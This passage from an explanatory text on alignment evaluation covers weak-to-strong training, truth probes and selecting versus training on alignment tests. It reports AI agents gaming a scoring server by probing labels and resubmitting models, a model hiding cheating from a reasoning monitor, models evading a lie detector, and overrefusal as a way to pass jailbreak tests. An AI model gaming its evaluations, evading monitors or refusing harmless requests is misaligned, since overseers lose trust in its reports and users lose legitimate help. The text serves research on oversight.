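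The students repeated some of the supervisor's predictable errors. They often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. Larger students shared fewer of these mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, since models trained on human text may imitate human errors easily.

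### A training loss that makes the stopping point less important

Burns and colleagues also changed the training so that the student could disagree with its supervisor. Let $f$ be the student's probability for one of the two answers, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the *confidence loss* is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

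The second term reinforces the student's own predictions, so a contradictory weak label has less effect. For the largest students, the weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. The rounding cutoff varies so that half the predictions in each batch become 1, which assumes that both answers are about equally common.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of stopping point matter less. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop gained 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. For small students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

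These results depend on selection using correct labels, which real supervisors of stronger models would not have. Burns and colleagues checked student models' answers against those labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the risk of choosing methods that only appeared to work, they kept the largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

### When early stopping matters in theory

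A student that fits the weak labels perfectly on unlimited training data is a copy of its supervisor, but the outcome is less obvious when data is limited. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed the limited-data case for small image networks and artificial data. Each image contains random noise and two signals that indicate the label. In their simulations, 40% of the images have only easy signals, 30% have only hard ones and 30% have one of each. The supervisor is too simple to learn the hard signals, so it guesses on images that have only those and is right about 85% of the time overall. The student can learn the hard signals from the mixed images, which the supervisor labels correctly because they also contain an easy signal.

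The effect of long training depended on the number of weakly labelled images:

- With 75, the student memorised the noise in its training images and ended about as accurate as its supervisor.
- With 2,000, it also fitted its training labels but ended more accurate than the supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training and then got worse.

In this setting, early stopping therefore mattered most with the most data. Oh and colleagues proved that a good early stopping point exists when data are abundant, but they observed the later decline only in simulations. A test on altered images of handwritten digits loosely fits this pattern. After 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 training images, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to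 4.0 points over five runs, so these differences could be due to chance.

The near-perfect student scores only about 85% against weak validation labels, because the supervisor that produced them is wrong on the rest of the images.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied networks in which training adjusts only the last layer, assuming unlimited data. They split the student's squared error into a part from what the student has not yet learned, which falls during training, and a part from the supervisor's accidental errors, which rises. The total ends up equal to the supervisor's error without early stopping, but stopping at the best time can reduce it to about the square of the supervisor's error, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. For example, a supervisor with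 an error of 0.01 could train a student with an error of around 0.0001.

The best time to stop training depends on how complex the target is. In data with $d$ dimensions, the student needs a training time of roughly $d^{k+1}$ to learn a pattern of degree $k$, where a higher degree means a more intricate pattern. A target that combines a simple pattern with a faint complex one may have no ideal stopping time, because the student copies the supervisor's errors on the simple part while it is still learning the complex part. In one such example, the student's error can fall only to the supervisor's error raised to the power 5/3. For a supervisor's error of 0.001, that is about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001.

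The developer can't use these formulas to decide when to stop training the student, because they require knowing the complexity of the target, which nobody can check. But they suggest that the stopping time need not be exact. If the supervisor can learn every part of the target, stopping at any time after the student has learned the target and before it reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity gives a large improvement. If the supervisor cannot represent some part, Oliveira and Paquette find that no stopping time helps much. All their results hold for very large $d$ and assume that the networks' random features behave like normally distributed ones. Their simulations support this assumption, but they have not proved it.

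### Contrast-consistent search

A developer can also do without the supervisor and rely on logic. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, so a model's internal representation of truth should give them opposite values. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns had proposed with other colleagues before the weak-to-strong experiments, looks for such a representation without labels:

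1. Turn each claim into a question and append "yes" to one copy and "no" to the other. Run both copies through the language model and record its *activations*, the numbers that one of its layers computes at the last token.
2. Subtract the average "yes" activations from every "yes" copy and the average "no" activations from every "no" copy. Otherwise the clearest difference between the copies would be the appended word.
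3. Train a *linear probe*, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. Let $p_i^+$ be its output for the "yes" copy of claim $i$ and $p_i^-$ its output for the "no" copy. Over $n$ claims, training lowers

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right].$$

4. Repeat the training from several random starting weights and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

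The first term of the loss penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. A probe that always returned 0.5 would have a loss of zero on the first term, but the second term adds 0.25. For outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, the second term adds only 0.0025.

The last step is a selection among candidates that differ only in their seed, and the proxy criterion is the loss that guided their training. It can make the result much steadier without making it more accurate. Suppose that training on a certain language model can end with any of the three probes in this invented example:

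| What the probe detects | Loss | Accuracy in judging truth | Chance from one random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer agrees with the user's opinion | 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| Whether the answer is true | 0.03 | 90% | 30% |
| Nothing useful | 0.20 | 50% | 20% |

With a single start, the average accuracy is 62%, with a standard deviation of 18 points across seeds. With ten starts, at least one almost always leads to the first probe, which has the lowest loss, so the standard deviation falls to about 1 point and the average accuracy to 50%. If the losses of the first two probes were swapped, the same ten starts would find the truth 97% of the time. Accuracy with restarts therefore depends on whether the probe with the lowest loss detects truth.

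The loss gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth rather than some other property. Take any property that some claims have and others lack, such as agreement with the user's opinion. A probe that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when a claim has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The loss is also zero for a probe that labels every true claim false and every false claim true. Adding claims doesn't help, because all these probes have zero loss on the new claims too. A property is ruled out if the language model's activations contain no direction that encodes it and reverses between the "yes" and "no" copies of a claim. Whether the probe finds truth is therefore an empirical question about real models.

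### Features more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 models in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a study involving Anthropic. They compared CCS with other ways of getting a model to separate true from false claims. One was *principal component analysis*, which uses the direction in which the differences between "yes" and "no" activations vary most. Another was *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels examples, receives them with its labels in the next prompt, and labels again. They also trained a probe on easy labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder claims.

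Their first challenge was data with a prominent feature other than truth. They took worked solutions to school maths problems and added features unrelated to correctness, such as signs of sycophancy, unusual punctuation or a change of tense. The methods did worse when the added feature was very prominent. The researchers also used political statements and online comments, where distracting features occur naturally. Although the prompt clearly specified the property to detect, most methods detected the political leaning of the statements and the toxicity of the comments instead.

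The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for sabotage by an AI agent may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this using sets of computer command sequences in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set, partly because of prominent features such as answer length, and many got worse as the share of safe examples grew.

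A likely reason is that the second step of CCS subtracts the average. Suppose truth shifts some activation by $+t$ when a claim is true and by $-t$ when it is false. If a share $\pi$ of the claims is true, the variance due to truth is $4\pi(1-\pi)t^2$. This equals $t^2$ in a balanced set but about $0.04t^2$ when 99% of the claims are true. In the 99% case, another feature that divides the claims evenly would account for as much variance as truth with shifts only a fifth as large. If all the claims are true, subtracting the average removes the effect of truth from the data.

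The third challenge included questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political value judgments, for which a good method should return intermediate scores. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics as about the maths. Bootstrapping classified every politically liberal answer as correct, and some unsupervised methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. The CCS loss encourages such overconfidence because it adds a penalty of 0.25 whenever a probe gives a claim and its negation a probability of 0.5 each.

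Canavan and colleagues tried training a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labelled claims together. They also tried ensembles, which combined the scores of many random probes or of several principal components. An ensemble of principal components avoided tracking the political leaning of the statements but still tracked the toxicity of the comments. Both remedies sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three challenges. The study did not cover weak-to-strong training, and some of its data were artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics.

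Even in this study, the researchers used correct answers to choose which layer's activations to use, picking the layer where CCS worked best on the unaltered maths problems. Someone looking for misconduct that people cannot recognise could not do this, and would have to choose the layer on a different task and hope that the choice carries over. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail without anyone noticing.

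### Tuning a confidence probe on easy questions

Probes can also estimate how likely a model is to be right, which helps people decide when to rely on an answer they cannot check. The usual measure of such estimates is the *Brier score* (lower is better), the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is correct and $y$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, consider a developer who has answers only to easy questions. The model gets nearly all of these right, so a probe trained on them learns to report high confidence on every question. Hager et al. therefore made the model worse on purpose, either by *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network, or by *unlearning*, which trains the model to do badly on selected questions. They trained the probe on the impaired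 model, then applied it to the original.

The developer still has to decide how much to impair the model, with no hard questions to test the result. Their rule is to choose the setting $h$ at which the probe's predictions $\hat p^{(h)}$ on easy questions vary most:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \operatorname{Var}[\hat p^{(h)}].$$

A probe that always outputs 99% cannot distinguish safe answers from doubtful ones, so some variation is necessary. But variation is not enough, since a probe that returned 0 or 1 at random would vary as much as possible. Hager and colleagues chose only among probes whose predictions varied within a set range, apparently a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.20, which would exclude such extremes. They illustrate the rule with Llama-3.1-8B, for which probes whose predictions varied more on easy questions had better Brier scores on hard ones.

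With settings chosen by this rule, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons on hard science questions, and unlearning in 10. On one question set, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 24.7% of questions correctly, dropout improved the score of the probe that reads the finished answer from 0.494 to 0.227. That is still worse than the 0.186 the developer would get by giving every answer a 24.7% chance of being correct, though nobody could know the model's accuracy without the correct answers. The probes mainly became less overconfident. In half of the comparisons, dropout made them worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

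The rule also assumes that users will ask hard questions. On an easy test, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six comparisons, while unlearning did about as well as no impairment or better in most cases. The developer could not have learned from the variance on easy questions whether users would ask easy or hard ones.

### Tuning an estimate of hidden miscalibration

A model's confidence can be right on average but too high on some kinds of question and too low on others. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) estimates the error for each question $x$ as $\delta(x) = \eta(x) - f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's confidence and $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that its answer is right. The method averages the observed errors $y - f$ over similar questions, where $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. One of its hyperparameters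 sets how similar two questions must be to count as neighbours.

Nobody can observe $\delta(x)$, so the developer cannot choose the hyperparameters by how well the estimate $\hat\delta(x)$ matches it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead add the estimate to the model's confidence and choose the setting with the lowest Brier score on validation questions. This rule needs to know which answers were correct, so it isn't label-free, but it does stand in for a quantity that nobody can measure. There is a good reason to trust it. On fresh questions, the expected score is

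$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - f - \hat\delta)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\delta - \hat\delta)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(1-\eta)\right].$$

The last term is the unpredictability of the answers. It is the same for every setting, so it cancels when the developer compares settings. A larger validation set therefore leads the developer to the setting with the smallest squared error. Adding more claims would not guarantee this for CCS, no matter how many were added.

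Kobalczyk and van der Schaar checked the rule on artificial data with a known $\delta(x)$, using 1,000 validation examples. They measured quality by the correlation between the estimated and true errors, and the median selection regret was 0.008. The rule ranked the settings less reliably when they performed about equally well, but a wrong choice then lowered the correlation only slightly. The estimates were worst when the true error was small and changed rapidly from one kind of question to another.

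The guarantee depends on correct values of $y$. If a weak supervisor marks the answers, $\eta(x)$ becomes the probability that the supervisor approves. The rule then selects the setting that best predicts the supervisor's approval, including approval of wrong answers.

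## Selecting with an alignment test compared with training on it

An *aligned* model pursues the goals its developers intend, while a misaligned one pursues other goals and may behave well only while someone is testing it. Since nobody can observe alignment directly, developers rely on tests, such as scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. They can use a test to choose among finished models or train a model to pass it. Both methods yield a model that passes, but the chance that it is aligned can differ greatly between them.

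### One test, two uses

Matt MacDermott described the difference in March 2025 with an example retold in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on using such tests in training. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) The example has four premises:

- A developer has a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model.
- Of the aligned models, 90% pass the test.
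- Of the misaligned models, 90% fail it.
- The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developer trains a model without using the test, discards the model if it fails the test, and tries another idea at random until a model passes. Of every 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. The test passes 90 from each group, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, it takes 5.6 attempts to get a model that passes.

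If the developer instead adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the test, training can remove the penalty by making the small change described in the fourth premise. In the extreme case, all 1,000 models pass but still only 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%. MacDermott considers this outcome likely but not certain, because nobody knows exactly how the penalty would affect training.

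He compares selecting with a test and training on it to two ways of giving a million pounds to a French speaker. A donor who stops passers-by and asks them to translate a French sentence will probably find a French speaker. A donor who puts the sentence on a poster with the offer will end up paying whoever looks up the translation first.

The 50% figure assumes that each model is an independent draw from the same list, that the pass mark stays fixed, and that earlier results do not influence what the developer tries next. It applies only to the model that finally passes. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes releases a misaligned model 50% of the time, compared with 9% for a developer who makes a single attempt and deploys nothing if the model fails.

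### Adding a second test

A second test that is also right 90% of the time can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table starts from 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are aligned.

| Errors of the two tests | Aligned models that pass both | Misaligned models that pass both | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 90 | 90% |
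| Correlation of 0.5 | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| Identical | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Running the first test twice gives the result in the last row if every model behaves the same way both times.

MacDermott accepts that selection achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to 2%. He suggests that several decent tests with independent errors could be as good as one very good test. In this pessimistic example, a model would have to pass seven such tests to have a better than 50% chance of being aligned.

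### When training ideas fail together

In the example, each training idea works or fails independently, but ideas from one research community may all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes then has only a 10% chance of ending up with an aligned model, because if no idea works, a misaligned one will eventually pass by mistake.

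In that case the number of failures matters. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance. If the first two fail and the third passes, the third has a 1.2% chance. The developer should therefore treat each failure as evidence against the whole list and at some point stop trying.

Resampling is most useful when some ideas work and others don't. Even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a few ideas would probably still fail.

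### When training on the test gives better odds

A reply to MacDermott points out that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned. If $A$ means that a model is aligned, $\bar A$ that it is not, and $T$ that it passes the test, Bayes' rule gives the odds of alignment after a pass as

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\bar A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \bar A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\bar A)}.$$

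The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how well the test separates the two kinds of model, and the second is the odds of alignment before the test. Both can depend on how the developer trains the model. In MacDermott's resampling case they are 9 and 1/9, so the odds of alignment after the test are even.

Suppose that penalising deception early in training, before the model is capable enough to evade the test, raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but misaligned models now pass 45% of the time instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, but the odds after a pass are 2 × 40/60 = 1.33, or a 57% chance of alignment. The developer also needs only 1.6 attempts on average to get a pass, which matters if each training run costs billions. Training on the test gives better odds after a pass whenever it raises the prior odds of alignment by a larger factor than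 it lowers the likelihood ratio.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* expresses the same trade-off as a single number, $R$. This is the ratio of aligned models to undetected misaligned ones after training on the monitor, divided by the same ratio without that training. Counting only models that pass, $R$ is 1/9 in MacDermott's training case and 1.33 in the example above.

In the post's simplest case, training only removes the models that the monitor catches, so $R$ is 1. Aligned models and undetected misaligned ones then both become more common, each growing from 9% of all models to 50% with MacDermott's figures. The post concludes that developers should almost never train on such a monitor unless they expect $R$ to be well above 1, because the training makes a dangerous model more likely to escape notice.

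Experiments suggest that $R$ can be above or below 1. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a study in which the research organisation FAR labelled training data with a lie detector based on a model's activations. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or if a strong penalty kept them close to their honest starting point.

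OpenAI had a worse result when it penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed cheating on programming tasks. The model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. The monitor had access only to the model's reasoning, not its actions, so hiding its intention to cheat may have been the model's easiest way to avoid the penalty.

### Which tests to keep for selection

Almost all alignment training already uses some proxy for good behaviour, such as a reward model or an AI judge. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends deciding which proxies to use in training and which to keep for evaluation.

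A test that developers keep out of training is useful only if it catches problems that the tests used in training miss. Even then, training on those other tests can weaken it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) reports that training on one monitor sometimes made another worse at detecting cheating, although the evidence comes from a single model in one environment. Developers can also accidentally train on a measure they meant to keep out of training, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

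### How repeated selection comes to resemble training

Developers usually look at which ideas scored well and try similar ones instead of resampling at random. They also aim for the highest score instead of a fixed pass mark. MacDermott acknowledges this but considers the process much closer to random search than to training, and notes that overfitting to a validation set is a much smaller problem in practice. The reply goes further and recommends using failures to decide which ideas to drop, because this works better than choosing at random.

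Learning from earlier scores makes the search more efficient, but the calculation that gave 50% no longer applies. If the developer responds to a failed test by making small changes to the same model and testing again, they are searching the region where, by the fourth premise, some misaligned model passes.

Selecting over several rounds can add much more quality and bias than selecting once from the same number of candidates. In the normal model, with unlimited data and standard deviations of 2 points for quality and 1.5 for bias, the best-scoring of 100 independent candidates is on average 4.0 points above the mean in quality and 2.3 in bias. The developer could instead test 100 candidates in ten rounds of ten, with each round consisting of variations on the previous winner with the same spread. Each round would then add an average of 2.5 points of quality and 1.4 of bias, for totals of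 25 and 14.

The guided search finds much better models as long as quality can keep rising. It becomes dangerous when quality nears its limit but the criterion still has flaws to exploit. If the variations now differ in quality by a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, each further round adds 0.2 points of quality and 2.2 points of bias.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guided search of this kind at Anthropic. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The agents did not have the correct labels, so they sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score called performance gap recovered. A score of 1 means the strong model did as well as it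 would have if trained on correct labels. The agents could submit as often as they liked and shared their findings, so earlier scores shaped later ideas.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success, because they used the same test examples throughout the search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set, although part of it came from different sources than the training data.

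Some agents also gamed the score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the highest score and used it to train the next generation, so lucky gains could carry over. Agents worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a maths task, an agent ignored the weak teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

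The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was extremely low, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that used them.

Results on new data are better evidence that the methods work. The researchers applied two of them to maths and coding, changing only the hyperparameters. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, where its score was about twice the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

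A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, raised the evaluation result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. The method tested corrects weak labels using the strong model's own initial preferences, which were too faint on the production data to correct much. The researchers suspect that a better prompt or scoring method could have drawn out clearer preferences.

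### Hidden tests in the follow-up study

A follow-up study separates the search from the final test more carefully. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a text it is processing. The agents tested their methods on small open models. The researchers used three sets of tests:

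1. The agents tried to raise the average score on three to five named benchmarks per failure, without access to the test examples.
2. The researchers took the leading methods and chose the one that did best on a further benchmark, which they had hidden from the agents.
3. They tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that has an AI auditor invent scenarios and talk to the model. They did not use the Petri results to choose anything.

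The method with the highest score in the first step beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen in the second step also beat the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison. These results are more convincing than the search scores, which Chen and colleagues describe as biased upwards because each is the best of about 150 noisy results.

For two of the failures, the researchers also ran Petri on lower-ranked methods. The table shows the audit scores on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

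| Method's rank on the agents' benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Choosing a method from the middle of the ranking would have achieved nearly all of the improvement. One would expect this if further selection mostly exploits the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues offer two other explanations. The small models may already have been about as safe as they could become, or safety may still have been improving too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

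Searching on a single benchmark gave less reliable results. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on the benchmark that guided the search. On three other benchmarks, it closed −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4% of the gap. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the winning methods' scores on unseen benchmarks barely changed on average.

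A model could also pass the jailbreak experiment easily by refusing more requests of every kind, so the researchers rejected any method that made a model refuse harmless requests noticeably more often. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%, so selecting by that benchmark alone would have favoured models that refuse too much.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had deliberately exploited the optimizer's curse by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping that noise would give it a higher score. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its failure. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

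In a further experiment, the researchers used Petri to guide the search. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the agent selected for the Petri score, the 65% may be too high and is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study.

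## How to detect the bias that remains

A developer needs information from outside a proxy to find out whether the proxy has led to the wrong choice. The Petri audits were better evidence than the search scores because nobody had used them to choose a method. But Petri relies on an AI auditor that makes errors, so its scores are also a proxy.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal bias

Suppose the developer has scored so many examples that no noise is left and $s_i = q_i + b_i$ for every candidate. Take any numbers $d_i$, one for each candidate, and define

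$$q'_i = q_i + d_i, \qquad b'_i = b_i - d_i.$$

Then $q'_i + b'_i = s_i$, so the new qualities and biases give the same scores as the old ones. Since the $d_i$ are arbitrary, the scores are consistent with every ranking of the candidates by quality.

In the medical example, the judge's unlimited scores are 76 for checkpoint C and 79 for D. These scores are consistent with the true qualities of 72 and 67 and biases of 4 and 12, but they are equally consistent with qualities of 72 and 75 and a bias of 4 for both.

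Adding more proxies does not invalidate the proof, because the same $d_i$ can be subtracted from every proxy's bias at once. Averaging many proxies helps only if their errors are largely independent, and the developer cannot confirm this from the scores. An assumption about the size of the bias can also show that a lead is partly real. If the developer knew that the biases of any two checkpoints differed by less than 3 points, D's 3-point lead would have to include some real difference in quality. Without such knowledge, the developer needs gold labels.

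### Measuring noise first and bias second

A developer with some gold labels can divide the winner's lead into its parts by comparing the winner with a reference model picked without looking at its score. The figures are expected values for the ten candidates in the normal model with the original amount of data, assuming the reference is at the candidates' average.

1. Record the chosen model's lead on the examples used for selection. Here it is 6.0 points.
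2. Score both models on fresh examples with the same proxy. The lead falls to 2.5 points, and the 3.5 points lost were noise.
3. Obtain gold labels for both models' answers to the fresh examples. The lead falls to 1.6 points, and the 0.9 points lost were bias.

The remaining 1.6 points reflect quality. If the developer skipped the second step, the whole 4.4-point drop might look like bias, although more data would have removed most of it.

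A single audit will not reproduce these averages, because the new measurements are noisy too. If the fresh sample is the same size as the original, each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A lead of 2.5 points on the fresh sample would then be indistinguishable from zero. The fresh sample therefore has to be much larger than the original, and both models should answer the same questions so that some of the noise cancels.

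The third step also requires the proxy and the gold labels to use the same scale, such as the percentage of acceptable answers. A reward model's scores are not on such a scale, so the developer can compare how the reward model and the gold labels rank the candidates but cannot subtract one lead from the other.

### Why the losing candidates need labels too

If doctors mark only D's answers, the developer learns that the judge overrates D by 12 points. This doesn't show whether the choice was wrong, because the judge might overrate every checkpoint by 12 points.

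Adding one reference model helps but is not enough. With A as the reference, D leads by 11 points according to the judge and by 3 according to the doctors. The developer learns that the judge overstates D's lead over A by 8 points, but D still looks like the right choice. The developer would need labels for C to find out that C is better.

The labelled set should include some candidates drawn at random, even though labelling only those with the highest scores would cost less. When the top scores are nearly equal, any difference in quality between those candidates must be offset by a nearly equal and opposite difference in bias. The proxy will then look useless within that group, even if it separates good candidates from bad ones well overall.

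An audit of this kind can report several statistics, which may conflict. In the medical example, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and quality is 0.4, which seems moderately good, but selection regret is 5 points, compared with 3.75 for a random pick. If the checkpoints are in order of training, D is also the last one, so selecting by the judge gave the same result as keeping the final checkpoint. The rank correlation is also very uncertain, since 9 of the 24 possible orders of four checkpoints would give a value of at least 0.4. Reducing that uncertainty requires more labelled checkpoints rather than more labelled answers from these four.

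Regret is easy to overestimate because the candidate with the best gold labels may also have been lucky. Suppose ten candidates each get 75% of questions right, and the developer collects 200 independent gold labels for each. The top scorer will appear about 4.7 points better than a randomly chosen candidate, although the true regret is zero. To avoid this, the developer can identify the best candidate on one half of the labelled questions and measure its lead on the other half, as in the split-half comparisons of checkpoints.

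### How many gold labels a comparison needs

Suppose two checkpoints answer the same questions and exactly one of them is right on a share $p$. If their accuracies differ by $\delta$, the number of questions needed to detect the difference is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

The difference in correctness on one question is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is $p - \delta^2$. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference. The constant 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

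If only the first checkpoint is right on 6% of questions and only the second is right on 4%, then $p$ is 0.10 and $\delta$ is 0.02, and the developer needs about 1,950 questions. If the two checkpoints answered separate sets of questions, each with an accuracy of about 70%, the developer would need about 8,200 questions per checkpoint.

| Difference in accuracy | Exactly one right on 10% | Exactly one right on 20% |
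|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

When answers are short, the developer only has to label the questions on which the two checkpoints give different answers. If they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so labeling the question wouldn't help show which is better. In the example with 1,950 questions, as few as 195 labels could be enough if the checkpoints never gave two different wrong answers.

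Measuring the bias itself can take far more labels. Suppose the judge wrongly marks about 15% of each checkpoint's answers, and its errors are independent. The difference between its errors on the two checkpoints then has a variance of about 0.3 per question. Detecting the 8-point bias in favour of D would take about 370 questions with both answers labelled, and detecting a 0.9-point bias would take about 29,000. For most projects, an audit can therefore find a bias large enough to matter greatly but cannot rule out a small one.

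### Combining a few gold labels with many judged answers

A developer often has thousands of answers marked by an AI judge and a few hundred marked by people. On its own, the small set gives a noisy estimate and the large one a biased estimate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. If $f_j$ is the judge's mark for answer $j$ and $y_j$ the gold label, the estimate for one candidate is

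$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in L}(y_j - f_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of judged answers and $L$ a random sample of $n$ answers that also have gold labels. The first term is the judge's average, and the second corrects its average error. The developer does not need to know why the judge errs.

Suppose the judge marks 5,000 answers from each checkpoint and accepts 76% of C's and 79% of D's. Doctors also mark 200 of each checkpoint's answers. In this sample, the judge accepts 75% of C's answers and the doctors accept 71%, so subtracting the 4-point difference gives C a corrected score of 76 − 4 = 72%. The judge accepts 81% of D's answers and the doctors accept 69%, so D's corrected score is 79 − 12 = 67%, which puts it below C instead of above.

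A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat q = \bar y_L + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_L).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the judge. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance of the estimate, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero.

The gold labels still limit how precise the result can be. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of gold labels that would be equally informative on their own as

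$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the gold labels. With 200 gold labels, 5,000 judged answers and $\rho^2 = 0.5$, this comes to 385. An unlimited number of judged answers would raise it only to 400.

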